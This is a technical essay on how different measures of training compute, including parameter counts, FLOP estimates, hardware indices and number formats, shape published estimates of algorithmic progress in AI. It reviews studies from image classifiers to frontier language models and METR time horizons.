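If a developer trains every model in a family on the same D tokens, log C equals log N plus a constant, log 6D. A researcher can then estimate the slope θ from the parameter counts alone, without knowing D. Estimating the constant ν, however, requires the actual amount of compute. If an outside estimate of compute is four times too high for a whole family and θ is 10, the slope is unaffected but ν comes out 6 points too low.

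This matters because algorithmic progress shows up in comparisons between families. Suppose two families both gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the newer one scores 4 points higher at equal compute. The older family would need 2.5 times the compute to match it. Overestimating the newer family's compute fourfold would make the newer methods look worse than the old ones.

Even when compute is known exactly, the efficiency gap between two model families may depend on how much compute is used. If the newer family has a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the older has a slope of 10, and the two are level at 10²² FLOP, the newer one is 4 points ahead at 10²⁴ and 6 points ahead at 10²⁵. To catch up, the older family would need 2.5 times the compute at 10²⁴ and four times at 10²⁵.

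Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's capability into the compute that a reference family, such as Llama 2, would have needed to reach it. This puts models on one scale, but the resulting figure still measures capability, even though it is expressed in FLOP. Using it as a control for training compute would remove the differences in efficiency that a study of algorithmic progress is meant to measure.

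Later work supports the straight line more than any particular slope, since the within-family slopes that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated led to very different rates of progress. The OpenAI figures also show that models in a family must share post-training as well as pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have the same base model, and a line through them would be almost vertical.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents. Some predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a shared capability factor or a rating based on human preferences. The paper evaluates these methods by backtesting, which means using earlier data to predict results that are already known. Release date can do well on such a test as long as compute and algorithms keep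 improving together, so accurate forecasts are little evidence that a measure can separate compute from algorithmic progress.

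## How well do these measures control for gains in hardware?

A study of algorithmic progress shouldn't credit better methods with gains that came from faster or cheaper chips. The possible size of this error depends on how much of the growth in compute came from hardware, and on whether the proxy for compute reflects hardware gains at all.

### How much of the growth comes from faster chips

Developers can raise training compute by using faster chips, more chips or longer runs. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each for 63 frontier models released since 2018, all of which ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and dividing each logarithm by that of the total gives its share:

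| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 times | 0.149 | 24% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.228 | 37% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 0.185 | 30% |
| Training compute | 4.17 times | 0.620 | 100% |

The shares add up to only 91% because each quantity is missing for different models. If every model had all three figures, the trends would add up exactly to the trend in their product, since a least-squares line fitted to a sum is the sum of the lines fitted to its parts. But if the early models with a known training time happened to have unusually long training runs, the trend in training time would be too flat even though every figure was correct, and the other two trends wouldn't offset the error. Epoch AI calculates its shares as fractions of the three parts' sum instead of the total, which puts chip speed at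 about 27%.

Chip speed's share of compute growth can also change. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and the other two trends continued, chip speed would account for 40% of compute growth.

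Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster growth in chip speed than Epoch AI did. Speed in FP16, a 16-bit number format, doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by a factor of 1.62 a year. The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, in 2017, and Epoch AI's estimate rises to a factor of 1.6 a year if the data starts in 2017 instead of 2018.

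Computation per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip, because newer chips also cost more. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 was in 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar across all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

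Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, provides a rough check. It reports that since 2020, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year and training costs have grown 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar bought 1.43 times as much computation each year. On a logarithmic scale, that gain accounts for 22% of the growth in compute. Whether measured per chip or per dollar, hardware gains therefore account for roughly a quarter of compute growth, and developers achieved the rest mainly by spending more.

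### What each measure absorbs

A true FLOP count controls for every improvement in hardware speed and price. Training compute equals the money spent multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys, and a regression on this product gives the same result whichever of the two grew. If the researcher in the running example used spending alone, the time slope would include the growth in FLOP per dollar. That growth, 1.49 times a year, would raise measured algorithmic progress from 3.2 to 4.7 times a year.

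Parameter count controls for hardware gains only if developers use a stable proportion of them to increase model size. Suppose chips become ten times as fast, which takes just under seven years at 1.41 times a year, and developers use the whole gain to train better models. The table shows the result if the researcher estimates compute from size at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, b is held at 10, and developers split all other growth in compute evenly between size and data.

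| Use of the tenfold gain | Parameters | Tokens | True compute | Estimated compute | Measured algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times a year |
| All on data | No change | 10 times | 10 times | No change | 4.5 times a year |
| All on size | 10 times | No change | 10 times | 100 times | 2.2 times a year |

If developers split a hardware gain evenly between model size and training data, parameter count controls for it perfectly, even if the researcher knows nothing about the chips. If they put the whole gain into data, the compute estimate misses it, and the researcher credits better methods with improvements that came from faster chips. If they put it all into size, the estimate counts the gain twice, and the researcher underestimates algorithmic progress.

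Recent developers have been much closer to the middle row. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year while tokens per parameter triple, model size grows by only about 18% a year. Compute estimated from model size then grows 1.4-fold a year, which is 23% of the true growth on a logarithmic scale. If developers use the extra compute from faster chips as they use the rest, parameter count controls for only about a quarter of the hardware gain.

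### An index of hardware quality by year

Researchers who don't know which chips trained a model might try to control for hardware with an index that depends only on the release year, such as the speed of the best chip on sale. Call the index h, and suppose it rises by q orders of magnitude a year:

$$\text{score} = a + b_h\,(h_0 + q\,t) + g\,t = (a + b_h h_0) + (b_h\,q + g)\,t$$

The regression can only estimate the sum b_h q + g. In the running example without a control for compute, that sum is 11.2 points a year. With q at 0.15, a hardware coefficient of 10 leaves 9.7 points for the passage of time, a coefficient of 40 leaves 5.2, and a coefficient of 75 leaves almost nothing. All three fit the data equally well. The index also has the same value for every model from the same year, so it doesn't capture differences in the size of their training runs.

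Real chips improve in steps, so an index based on them wouldn't be a perfectly straight line, and a regression would produce an estimate. But that estimate would depend on what else happened when each new generation arrived. Blackwell chips began to sell in large numbers in late 2024, not long after reasoning models arrived and Epoch AI's capability index began to rise faster. A regression with a hardware index could easily attribute much of that speedup to the chips.

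A researcher could instead assume a value for the coefficient b and subtract the hardware trend. With b fixed at 10, this lowers the time slope from 11.2 to 9.7, which is equivalent to measured progress of 9.3 times a year. The subtraction removes the effect of faster chips, but the larger effects of more chips and longer runs still count as algorithmic progress. If the regression already includes true compute, the subtraction is a mistake because it corrects for faster chips a second time, and measured progress would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 times a year.

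An index of chip speed works better when it is based on the chips each developer used, since developers adopt new chips at different times. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the training time works better still.

### Operations per pass and hardware burden

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used this product (processors × speed × time) in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and called it hardware burden. They also measured the number of operations in one pass through the network, which they predicted from the network's size when a paper gave only the size. Hardware burden rises whenever the chips get faster, but operations per pass rise only if developers use the better hardware to build larger networks.

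They reviewed 1,058 papers and extracted results on nine benchmarks, mostly for recognising images and processing text. Few papers reported enough to calculate either measure:

| | Models | With operations per pass | With hardware burden | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 166 | 62 (37%) | 43 (26%) | 35 (21%) |
| All nine benchmarks | 609 | 126 (21%) | 137 (22%) | 62 (10%) |

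On ImageNet, operations per pass explained 43% of the variation in the logarithm of the error rate across 51 models, and hardware burden explained 45% across 13 models. These similar figures don't show that the measures are equally good, because 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 80% for the hardware burden figure. On four other benchmarks, with 13 to 33 models each, hardware burden explained between 29% and 68%.

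Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022 with 785 models from 1,527 papers. They replaced operations per pass with total operations during training, which is much closer to what a study of algorithmic progress needs. This figure was available for only 91 models (12%), hardware burden for 114 (15%), and both for 11.

In the revision, total operations explained 71% of the variation on ImageNet across 80 models, and hardware burden explained 70% across 104. But by the paper's count, only 36 ImageNet models have a figure for hardware burden. Adding the 80 with total operations and subtracting the 11 with both gives 105, so the second regression probably pooled the two measures. Similarly, the object detection regression has 20 models, which equals the 13 counted with hardware burden plus the 7 with operations. If the measures were pooled, the two ImageNet regressions share most of their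 data, so their similar fits are unsurprising.

Neither fit does much to separate the effect of compute from that of time, because both measures and accuracy improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues tested this separation for operations but not for hardware burden. Adding the release year to the 2020 regression raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 55% and left the coefficient on operations unchanged at two decimal places. Three years of better algorithms improved accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in computation, or 2.2-fold a year. They found the same rate in the revision with total operations. Separating the two effects may have been easier because many ImageNet models learn from the same roughly 1.2 million images, so the amount of data varied less than it does for language models.

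Thompson and colleagues consider hardware burden the less precise of the two measures, because it depends on how efficiently a program uses the chips. The formula has no term for utilisation, so wasting half of the chips' time doubles the hardware burden for the same training. In the 2020 version, they also rated every chip by its speed in FP32, a 32-bit format. NVIDIA's V100 reaches about 16 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 but 125 trillion in FP16 on its tensor cores, so hardware burden could understate the operations in an FP16 run by a factor of up to eight. As more developers switched to 16-bit training, this error would have grown and made algorithms appear to improve faster than they did.

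### Lower-precision number formats

An FP8 operation counts the same as a BF16 one, although it is less precise and takes half the time. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its totals for this, and for some older models it counts integer operations as floating-point ones.

Suppose all developers move from BF16 to FP8 over four years and perform twice as many operations on the same chips, but each FP8 operation contributes 90% as much to training as a BF16 operation. The FLOP count has then doubled, while useful compute has grown by a factor of 1.8. Measured algorithmic progress is therefore slightly too low, at 3.1 times a year instead of 3.2.

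One could instead weight each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares chip prices. The move to FP8 then adds nothing to recorded compute, because twice as many operations at half the width give the same total. The whole 1.8-fold gain goes into the time slope, and algorithmic progress appears to be 3.7 times a year, even though the developers trained the same models in both cases.

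Researchers can't easily correct for number format, because they often don't know which one a model used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. Both FP16 and BF16 took about three years to reach half of new models, and FP8 could become standard by around 2028 if it follows the same pattern. Early adopters tended to use more compute than most of their contemporaries. Errors from number format are therefore related to both compute and release date, which makes them more harmful than random errors. When the format of a recent model is unknown, Epoch AI usually assumes 16 bits. If the developer used FP8 at the same utilisation, a hardware-based estimate would be half the true number of operations.

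Whether lower precision counts as a hardware gain depends partly on the definition used. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) includes it if the chip supports the format directly, and cites an estimate that such specialisation improved price-performance up to tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress, for combining speeds measured in formats from FP16 down to FP4 into a single trend, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

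The gain from lower precision could also be credited to algorithms, because a chip's FP8 circuits are useless for training until researchers find a way to keep the model stable, which is still a problem with 4-bit formats. A reasonable compromise is to treat the extra operations as hardware gains and any improvement in what a model learns from each operation as algorithmic progress. An unadjusted FLOP count does this automatically. For forecasts, though, it helps to separate the gain from lower precision, because developers can't keep halving the number of bits.

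### Memory, networking and utilisation

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of GPU memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, that is about an eightfold increase, compared with about 130-fold for FP16 speed. A faster chip with the same memory will spend more time waiting for data, unless programmers find ways to avoid this.

Utilisation seems to have risen slightly. Epoch AI found that it grew 1.1 times a year among the 22 frontier models with an estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. An operation count accounts for this gain, because better utilisation lets the developer perform more operations. A hardware-based estimate that assumes 40% utilisation for every model leaves it out, which would raise measured progress in the running example from 3.2 to 3.5 times a year.

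Memory and networking also affect which models developers can build. Chips have to hold all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, not just the active ones. More memory and faster links between chips make it practical to add experts, which can improve performance without adding many operations per token. A regression on FLOP counts this improvement as better methods, even though better hardware helped make it possible.

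### Algorithms that need new chips

Hardware can also determine when an algorithm becomes useful. According to Thompson and colleagues, deep learning was still too slow for large applications in 2009. Moving it to GPUs made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Many of the ideas behind AlexNet were older, but researchers couldn't have tested them at that scale on earlier hardware.

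*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes hardware and algorithmic gains as factors that multiply. Over the seven years of the 44-fold algorithmic gain mentioned earlier, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient under Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement. The combined gain is about 480-fold. Multiplying the two is straightforward if each gain would have been the same without the other.

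The share of a gain that we attribute to hardware can depend on whether we introduce the hardware or the new method first. Suppose a new chip doubles the compute a developer can afford, and a new method is useless on the old chip but triples efficiency on the new one. The total gain is sixfold. If we introduce the chip first, hardware contributes a factor of 2 and the method a factor of 3. If we introduce the method first, it contributes nothing, and hardware contributes the full factor of 6. A regression that controls for FLOP gives the first answer, because the extra operations are included in compute and the better use of them appears in the time slope.

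The transformer may be an example of an algorithmic gain that depended on better hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might improve efficiency by only a factor of 20, compared with the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give over the same period. Developers needed large training runs to get the transformer's full benefit, and faster chips helped them reach that scale. Even with an exact FLOP count, we can't tell how much of that benefit they would have had if chips had stopped improving in 2017.

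## How much do published estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the compute measure?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 2 times a year to about 60 times a year. Some of this spread comes from how researchers measured compute, but they also studied different periods and different kinds of performance. Many researchers report a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. A halving time of T months equals progress of 2^(12/T) times a year, so 12 months means a factor of 2 and 6 months means a factor of 4.

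### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem of missing compute data by training the models themselves. They reimplemented 15 popular open-source image classifiers, with few changes to the settings, and compared how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, or falling by a factor of 1.7 a year. This result applies to only one test and one level of accuracy. On an English-to-French translation test, they found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model, which is a fall by a factor of nearly 4 a year.

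In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation to published results for 124 ImageNet models. Most of the papers didn't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu calculated it from the architecture, the number of images and the number of passes through the data. When they had to estimate it from chips and training time instead, they often assumed 30% utilisation. They kept at most three models per paper and left out reimplementations and models whose architecture came from an automated search.

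"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" models accuracy as depending on effective compute multiplied by effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Each grows with the logarithm of the actual amount and with the year. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25), equivalent to progress of 2.5 times a year (1.4 to 10). The yearly gain in the use of data was indistinguishable from zero. The paper uses compute rather than model size as the input because compute fitted the results better, but it doesn't report what rate of progress model size would have given.

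Erdil and Besiroglu estimate faster progress than Hernandez and Brown, who used AlexNet's accuracy as their target. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this target is easy, which makes progress look slower. By their calculation, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. But the easier target does not fully explain the gap, because AlexNet scored about 63% and their halving time for 60% is still half of Hernandez and Brown's.

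Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown's retrained models benefited from modern software libraries, which hid some of the progress. This is unconvincing if compute is measured by counting operations, because a better library mostly performs the same operations in less time. The library matters more when researchers estimate compute from training time and an assumed utilisation. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the two results don't conflict.

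### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues didn't need published FLOP figures either, because they entered parameter counts and dataset sizes into a scaling law separately. They collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and could use around 231. A usable model needed a publication date, a parameter count, a dataset size and a loss on one of three standard collections of text. If a paper gave no parameter count, they took it from the earlier model that the paper followed, from other papers or from the architecture. They left out models that used distillation, pruning, document retrieval or automated architecture search, because these probably scale differently.

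Effective parameters and effective data each have a doubling time in their equation. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

The fit constrains the sum of the parameter and data trends much more tightly than either trend alone. Across refits of the equation to random resamples of the models, a higher trend for parameters came with a lower one for data, and their sum was positive in about 95% of cases. In the central estimate, nearly all the progress is in the use of data.

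They chose the equation by testing about 90 versions of it (15 forms, each with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients). Some forms let efficiency improve only for parameters or only for data. Others gave each text collection its own rate of progress, or let the scaling exponents change over time. For each version, they left out one model, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the left-out model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

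The preferred version has separate constants for each text collection but a single rate of progress, and its average squared error was about 0.048. Another version reached 0.042, but it has two more coefficients and a different rate for each collection. Versions that predict about equally well can imply quite different rates of progress, so good predictions don't guarantee a correct split between compute and algorithms.

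The abstract of the first version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred equation alone. The abstract of the later conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, based on many equations combined, so the widths of the two intervals aren't directly comparable. The table uses 95% intervals throughout to allow comparison.

| | First version (months) | Later version (months) |
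|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Many equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Two changes account for the remaining differences. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, and they changed how they combined the equations. At first they pooled the ten best combinations of equation form and penalty, which could include the same form several times. Later they used one version of each form, which better represents how much the estimate depends on the form.

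### The same models with other measures of compute

In their main analysis, D is the size of the dataset, not the number of training tokens, so it ignores repeated passes through the same text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested other definitions:

| Meaning of D | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) | 3.9 times |
| Training tokens | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) | 16 times |
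| Training tokens, assuming one pass if unknown | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) | 130 times |
| Training tokens, with repeats discounted | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) | 12 times |
| Repeats discounted, assuming one pass if unknown | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) | 4.2 times |

(The paper gives the lower end of the main interval as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rose.)

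The formula 6ND requires the number of training tokens, so the second row is closest to training compute as this literature usually defines it. It gives progress four times as fast as the headline figure, probably because some models trained for 100 to 1,000 passes over their data. If those were mostly older models with small datasets, counting the repeated passes raises compute in the early years, so growth in compute explains less of the improvement.

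Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues prefer dataset size because a model learns less each time it sees the same text. That is a good reason when the aim is to predict loss, but processing a repeated token takes as many operations as processing a new one. Requiring a known number of passes also excludes about 100 models, so the two estimates don't cover the same set of models. The intervals are too wide to establish that the true rate is 16 rather than 4, but the choice of measure clearly affects the estimate.

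Replacing parameters and data with their product, total compute, changed the estimate even more. The halving time fell to between 1 and 5 months, or progress of 5 to 4,000 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues rejected this version because a single compute term ignores the balance between model size and data. It treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² of each. Tokens per parameter varied by more than five orders of magnitude in their sample, so real models were often badly balanced too.

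The estimated exponent on compute in this version was only 0.004, and dividing by such a small number makes the estimate of algorithmic progress enormous. Attenuation causes the same pattern. The paper describes this version's predictions as far worse than those of any other, which is slightly overstated. Its average squared error was 0.055, worse than the preferred version's 0.048 but better than the 0.063 of a scaling law without any algorithmic progress.

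They also made a cruder check that uses compute directly. For two earlier models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, they looked for later models with similar loss and known training compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months in one case and every 16.6 months in the other, so it fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2 each year. In the first version, the same check gave halving times of 5.9 to 14.9 months, depending on the starting model.

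### A 22,000-fold gain that small experiments can't reproduce

A halving time of 7.5 months compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Small differences in the halving time change this result greatly. The gain would be 7,400-fold at 8.4 months and about 210,000-fold at 6.1 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

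In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind this figure. They trained their own models and counted operations with a profiler, so they didn't need published compute figures for the experiments. In a set of ablations, they started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

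Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple calculation applied within each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that keeps a network's internal values in a stable range gave a factor of 1.87, while simplifying that step gave only 1.09. Replacing an old optimiser with a modern one gave 1.87, and changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

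The gains from separate improvements also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, the model needed 1.33 times the compute, not the 3.43 times implied by the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Combining published gains that were measured separately will therefore tend to overstate progress.

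All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a gain of about 7.9-fold at this scale. Estimates from other papers add factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues fill most of this gap with innovations that help more in larger runs. In their scaling experiments, ten times the compute lowered the reducible part of the loss by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. They extrapolated to a typical leading run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

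| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total gain equals 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, tokenizers or innovations that nobody tested, or from errors in the extrapolation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. Gundlach and colleagues also say that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the transformer's share.

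Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got a far smaller figure for the transformer, 8.4-fold at 10²² FLOP. In their equation, a transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so its advantage can't grow with scale as it does in the experiments. Both calculations use sensible compute figures, and they disagree because of the form of their equation.

A single efficiency figure is therefore incomplete without a compute budget and a reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% would expect future models to beat today's methods by a growing margin, even though the developer in this example had discovered nothing new.

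A regression can also mislead when developers with more compute have better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, who found that correcting for this could make estimates of algorithmic progress an order of magnitude smaller.

### Frontier models since 2023

Ho, Denain and colleagues started from their capability score, which covers 179 models and uses no compute data. They then set capability equal to k times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus a term for algorithm quality. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose compute is well documented, and applied it to leading models from all developers.

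The average k was 0.168, and the quality of algorithms among leading models rose by 0.297 points a year. Algorithmic progress is then:

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6\ \text{times a year}$$

The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The original LLaMA models give 5 times a year (95% interval 2 to 10), Llama 2 gives 4 (1 to 10) and Llama 3.1 gives 20 (7 to 50). The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because that family's capability rose less with compute, and Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why it did. They are suspicious of the estimate but have no strong reason to exclude it.

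The choice of leading models also affects the estimate. The figure of 6 comes from the most capable models at each date. Using the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead gives 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Both figures exclude distilled models, whose own training compute leaves out what the teacher used. For closed models, the public evidence about which models were distilled limits how well this filter works.

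In an informal analysis posted on an online forum, one author argues that progress is much faster, at up to 60 times a year. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the author fitted a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across levels was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57. But the rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, and some of the lines went through only two or three models. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

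A critic argued that two models with unusually high compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. The author removed both and still got 16 and 44, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. The author also excluded models whose compute estimates were only speculative, including many closed models. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Including it would have lowered the starting point and made the line less steep.

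The forum author and Ho, Denain and colleagues also measured somewhat different things. The forum author measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, which can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate should matter to a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous capability will become cheap, while forecasting next year's best models requires the rate at the frontier.

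### Compute and the length of tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) related this growth to two measures of compute.

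For algorithmic progress they used the training compute of individual models. They wrote the growth of the time horizon as an effect of compute multiplied by the combined growth of compute and algorithms, then solved for algorithms:

$$\text{growth of algorithms} = \frac{\text{growth of time horizon}}{\text{effect of compute}} - \text{growth of compute}$$

Growth rates here are in natural logarithms per year, so a doubling every seven months is 1.19. Dividing that by the study's estimate of the effect of compute, 0.454, gives a combined growth rate of about 2.6. The study estimated algorithmic growth at 1.265, which is a factor of 3.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37). Its sample was all the models in METR's data except Chinese models and those without a compute estimate from Epoch AI.

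Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Llama's time horizons came from tests on METR's tasks, though the testing was less careful than usual, and the researchers imputed Qwen's from benchmarks. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the largest models had fewer tokens per parameter than the small ones. The researchers therefore also tried replacing each model's actual compute with the amount that a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. With this measure, a single slope for both families explained 95% of the variation within them, compared with 91% using actual compute.

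The researchers used the adjusted measure to estimate the effect of compute, but Epoch AI's unadjusted figures to estimate its growth. The two are consistent only if the balance between model size and training data stayed about the same across METR's models. The researchers think it probably did, but if developers moved further from the best balance, useful compute grew more slowly than the FLOP count and algorithmic progress was faster than 3.5 times a year.

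Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's total research compute for their main forecast, including experiments as well as training. They reconstructed it for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data, assuming that serving customers cost nothing in 2018 and 2022. They also had to guess at chips, prices and utilisation to convert dollars to FLOP. Compute measured this way grew at almost the same rate as the time horizon.

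Total research compute can't provide a separate estimate of algorithmic progress here, because the forecast assumes that experiments drive that progress. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast, and the time horizon grows half as fast too. With OpenAI's spending projections, AI becomes able to do month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The assumption that experiments drive progress is contestable, since researchers' ideas also matter. The advantage of using total research compute is that no one has to guess how much compute went into a particular model.

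### If outsiders overestimated closed models

Suppose that compute estimates for leading closed models were accurate at first but four times too high by the end of the period, an error about as large as Nesov's revision for Claude Opus 4. Correcting this error would raise some estimates of algorithmic progress and lower others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues both estimated the effect of compute using open models, so errors in the compute figures for closed models affect only the estimated growth of compute. If the overestimate grew steadily to a factor of four over T years, correcting it would multiply measured annual progress by 4^(1/T). Over three years, the estimate of 6 times a year would rise to about 9 times a year. Over the six years of METR's data, the estimate of 3.5 times a year would rise to about 4.5. These are upper limits for an error of this size, because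 both samples include open models with good compute data.

In the forum analysis, the error would usually work in the opposite direction. Closed models are often the first to reach a capability, and smaller open models match them later, so overestimating the first model's compute makes the later reduction in compute look too large. If the starting figure were four times too high and the line covered two years, the true rate would be half the measured one, for example 8 times a year instead of 16. Overestimating the compute of a closed model at the end of the line would make the rate look too low.

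| Study | Source of the compute data | Progress per year | Range | After correcting overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Own training runs | 1.7 times | Not available | No change |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Architecture, images and passes | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 | Little change |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Parameters and dataset size | 3.0 times | 1.4 to 130 | Little change |
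| Gundlach and colleagues | Own runs, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 | Slightly lower |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Epoch AI's estimates | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Higher |
| Forum analysis | Epoch AI's better estimates | 16 to 57 times | 2 to 30,000 | Usually lower |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Epoch AI's estimates | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | Higher |

The ranges aren't comparable. Some are statistical intervals, the forum's is the spread between score levels, and Gundlach and colleagues' covers only a 25% change in the exponent gap. A lower compute budget for 2023 would slightly reduce Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The older studies hardly depend on closed models, but they end before reasoning models arrived.

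Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the gains in model capabilities up to 2023 to more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25–70% of the gains in image classification, depending on the models they compared. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but these older studies don't support that for the periods they covered.

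The newer estimates are closer to Kaplan's view. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 points a year, of which 0.297, or 54%, came from algorithms. The fourfold correction over three years raises that share to 68%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms supplied about half of the growth before any correction. If outsiders overestimated compute by more and more each year, it is fair to say that algorithms "dominated".

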